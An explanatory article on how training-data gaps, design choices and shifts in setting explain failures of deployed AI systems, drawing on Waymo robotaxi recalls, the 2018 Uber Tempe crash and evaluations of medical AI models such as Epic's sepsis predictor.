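A Waymo car on Interstate 280 briefly used the shoulder to try to get past a police traffic break, in which a patrol car with flashing lights weaves across all lanes to slow the vehicles behind it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by his first traffic break after moving to California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. Traffic breaks may have been rare in the Waymo car's training data, though a rule for overtaking slow vehicles could have caused the same behavior.

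All 13 spring events fell on three days. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly, but Waymo's cars run nearly the same software, so a layout that misleads one is likely to mislead others. The same thing happened in Phoenix in December 2023, when two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in quick succession. *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (Shepardson, 2024) reports that a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and that Waymo's software predicted its movement wrongly. For counting gaps in the data, seven cars passing through the same cones are closer to one new example than to seven, much like successive frames of a video.

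### Hand signals and school buses

Waymo's other recall in November concerned intersections where a person directs traffic. One of its cars obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall. A few weeks without a reported repeat is too short a time to show that the update worked.

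An earlier Waymo recall covered software that let cars pass stopped school buses. In September 2025, one car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had folded away its stop sign. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* limits the defect to software released from 20 August 2025 and replaced on 5 November. If earlier versions handled buses correctly, a software change probably introduced the fault, and a shortage of bus images would not explain it.

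But Claims Journal reported that most of the violations NHTSA is now investigating happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. Either the August release was not the only cause, or the November release didn't remove the fault.

The possible causes in the table for each robotaxi failure are inferences, except for the two explanations Waymo gave for the construction-zone failures and the software dates for the school-bus failures.

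| Scene | Examples that may have been missing | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | Deep water on fast roads | Sensors that can't measure depth; a rule that slows the car when it should stop; a map without flood-prone sections |
| Closed freeway lane | Unusual signs and arrangements of cones | Wrong priority among hazards; planned closures missing from the map |
| Traffic break | Patrol cars weaving across lanes | A rule for passing slow vehicles |
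| Hand-directed intersection | Officers hidden by other vehicles | A blocked view; no memory of the last signal |
| Smoke at a fire | Very thick smoke | Blocked cameras and lasers; no cones |
| School bus | Buses with the stop sign still out | A fault introduced by a software release |

### The Tempe crash

Investigators with access to a car's internal records can tell these causes apart. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the driving system's outputs in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

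The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It was travelling at about 43 mph and was roughly 108 metres away, several times the distance it needed to stop. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect her steady movement into the car's path. It also could not classify her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

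The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to prevent hard braking for false alarms, which left only 0.2 seconds, or about 4 metres of travel. If full braking at 7 metres per second squared had begun without the delay, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 15 mph instead of 39 mph.

More training images of people pushing bicycles might have made the labels steadier, but they would not have stopped the software from discarding her path or removed the one-second delay. A check of the training data could have shown that such images were rare, but it would not have revealed either design choice.

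The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. The car's perception errors were therefore only part of the explanation, even though a person crossing in an unexpected place seems an obvious example of a data gap.

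### Waymo's injury record

Waymo's cars have a good average safety record despite their recalls. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Waymo's own analysis, which Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). By the earlier calculation, this distance is more than enough to compare injury rates but not enough to compare death rates.

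A low average and repeated failures on rare scenes are compatible, as an invented example shows. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and a robotaxi fleet has 0.72, which is 82% fewer. The fleet then starts using roads where it meets an unusual lane closure once every 100,000 miles. It enters the closed lane half the time, and one entry in a hundred injures someone. That adds

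10 closures × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.05 injury crashes per million miles.

The total rises to 0.77, still 81% below the human rate. A component that fails at half of all unusual closures changes the average by about one percentage point. The extra risk falls largely on road workers, who gain little from the cars' better performance elsewhere.

The closed-lane events from October and November involved no injuries, so they would not have changed the injury comparison even if the analysis had run to the end of the year. They still matter as warnings, because the cars were driving where people might be working.

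The average also depends on which roads the fleet drove. Waymo began offering public freeway rides in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. The 270 million miles therefore include at most about eight months of public freeway service, with interruptions, and provide much less evidence about freeway closures than about ordinary city streets. To show how reliably its cars handle closures, Waymo would have to report how many they encountered and how many they entered, but the recall reports give only the number entered.

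### Expansion to new cities

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) links Waymo's expansion into 15 US cities with a stream of situations that its cars cannot handle. Expansion could cause this because more cars encounter rare scenes more often, and new places contain scenes that the old ones did not.

The first effect is that a larger fleet encounters rare scenes more often, even if the software and the roads stay the same. If a certain scene occurs once in 10 million miles, a fleet that drives 1 million miles a week encounters it about every ten weeks, and one that drives 5 million encounters it about every two. Waymo's recall in early 2024 covered 444 cars, while its recalls in November 2026 covered 4,488. The number of incidents could therefore rise even if each car had become safer.

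The second effect is that moving into a new city can lower coverage even if the dataset loses no examples. Suppose the developers list 100 relevant combinations of conditions in their present cities, and their data include 95 of them. A new city adds 20 combinations, of which the data include 5. Coverage falls from 95% to 83%. The developers may not notice, because they can only add the new combinations to the list once they know about them. For example, someone who had never lived in California might not know to include traffic breaks.

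A Good-Turing estimate from the cities where the cars already drive doesn't apply to a new city, because the mix of roads is different. Waymo has been preparing for more than 20 other cities, including Tokyo and London, where people drive on the left. Much of what the cars have learned will probably carry over, as it did in some of the driving experiments, but good results in Phoenix can't show how much.

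Freeway driving similarly changed the inputs Waymo's cars faced in cities where they already operated. The cars used freeways in only five areas before the pause, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Removing freeways from the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the cars are designed to operate, restores the earlier coverage but makes the service more limited.

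### Medical models at new hospitals

Medicine offers firmer evidence because outside researchers can compare a model's outputs with what happened to every patient, including those for whom it raised no alarm. They can therefore calculate how often the model fails, which the robotaxi reports don't allow.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software company Epic had developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis.

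At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one who had it. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not receive antibiotics in time, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

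This is strong evidence that the model worked poorly at Michigan, but not that Epic's data lacked patients like Michigan's. When Epic developed the model, it defined sepsis differently, based partly on what clinicians had recorded and done. A model trained to predict doctors' actions may do badly at predicting the illness, however varied the patients in its training data are. The correct answers may therefore have changed as well as the inputs.

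In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained and tested models on 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those institutions, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

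About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of the NIH images. A rule that ranked patients only by institution reached an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. Another network could identify the institution from the image almost perfectly. The pneumonia model could therefore have gained much of its apparent accuracy by recognizing the institution, a shortcut similar to that of the model that relied on the make of scanner.

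To test this, Zech and colleagues trained new models on data in which they varied the share of pneumonia cases at each institution. Models trained with a larger difference between the two institutions' shares were more accurate on images from those institutions, but not on images from Indiana. This is better evidence about training data than the sepsis study, because the researchers controlled the data themselves.

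Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined the public summaries of 691 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed onto the market. The summaries left out the size of the training sample for 53% of devices and the patients' demographic details for 96%. For most of these devices, a hospital couldn't use the summary to check whether the training data resembled its own patients.

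*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed the testing of 903 devices rather than their training data. It found reported clinical performance studies for 56% of them. Fewer than a third of those studies gave results by sex, and fewer than a quarter by age group. The averages in the other studies could hide a high error rate for one sex or age group.

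Recalls of medical devices, like recalls of cars, are hard to interpret. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) reports 182 recalls, which affected 60 of 950 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation. Early recalls could occur because hospitals quickly met conditions that the tests had left out, but ordinary software faults also tend to appear early.

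### Learning from incidents

Developers use failures of deployed systems to improve the next version. At Waymo, a learned component called the Critic searches millions of road miles each week for undesirable driving and passes the hardest cases to engineers. The engineers can rebuild a scene in simulation, vary the positions and speeds of other vehicles, and use the variations to train and test new software. Waymo found the school-bus event of September 2025 through this kind of field monitoring.

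The process starts only after a car has encountered the scene. One gap was discovered when an empty car in smoke disrupted a fire scene, but another might be discovered only when a car kills a pedestrian. Near misses can also reveal gaps if someone recognises them. If the Critic has learned from the same data as the driving software, it may share some of the software's gaps and miss behaviour it should report.

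Simulation can find some failures before they happen on the road. Waymo searches for rare events by running tens of billions of simulated miles a week, in which other vehicles react to its car. The company acknowledges that nobody can find every unusual case on the road. A simulator can rearrange cones in thousands of ways, but it won't produce a traffic break unless its developers or its training data supply something similar.

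A fix also needs its own evidence that it works. Showing with 95% confidence that cars enter fewer than 1% of closed lanes would take about 300 independent closures without an entry, by the 3/n rule for failure-free tests. Waymo resumed freeway driving nine days after it began installing the June update, and it didn't state in its recall report how many closures it had tested. Recreating the May closures as tests would not have been enough, because software trained on those scenes could pass them and still fail at a different arrangement of cones. Claude models trained on near copies of a test likewise still failed in other situations.

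When a hospital's model misses a case of sepsis, the patient looks like any other whom doctors diagnosed late, so the software's failure may go unreported. After criticism of its sepsis model, Epic changed its definition of sepsis and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it, STAT reported in 2022. A hospital can also test a model for several months by hiding its alerts from staff and comparing them with what happens to patients. This can reveal problems before the model affects treatment, though rare conditions may not appear during the trial.
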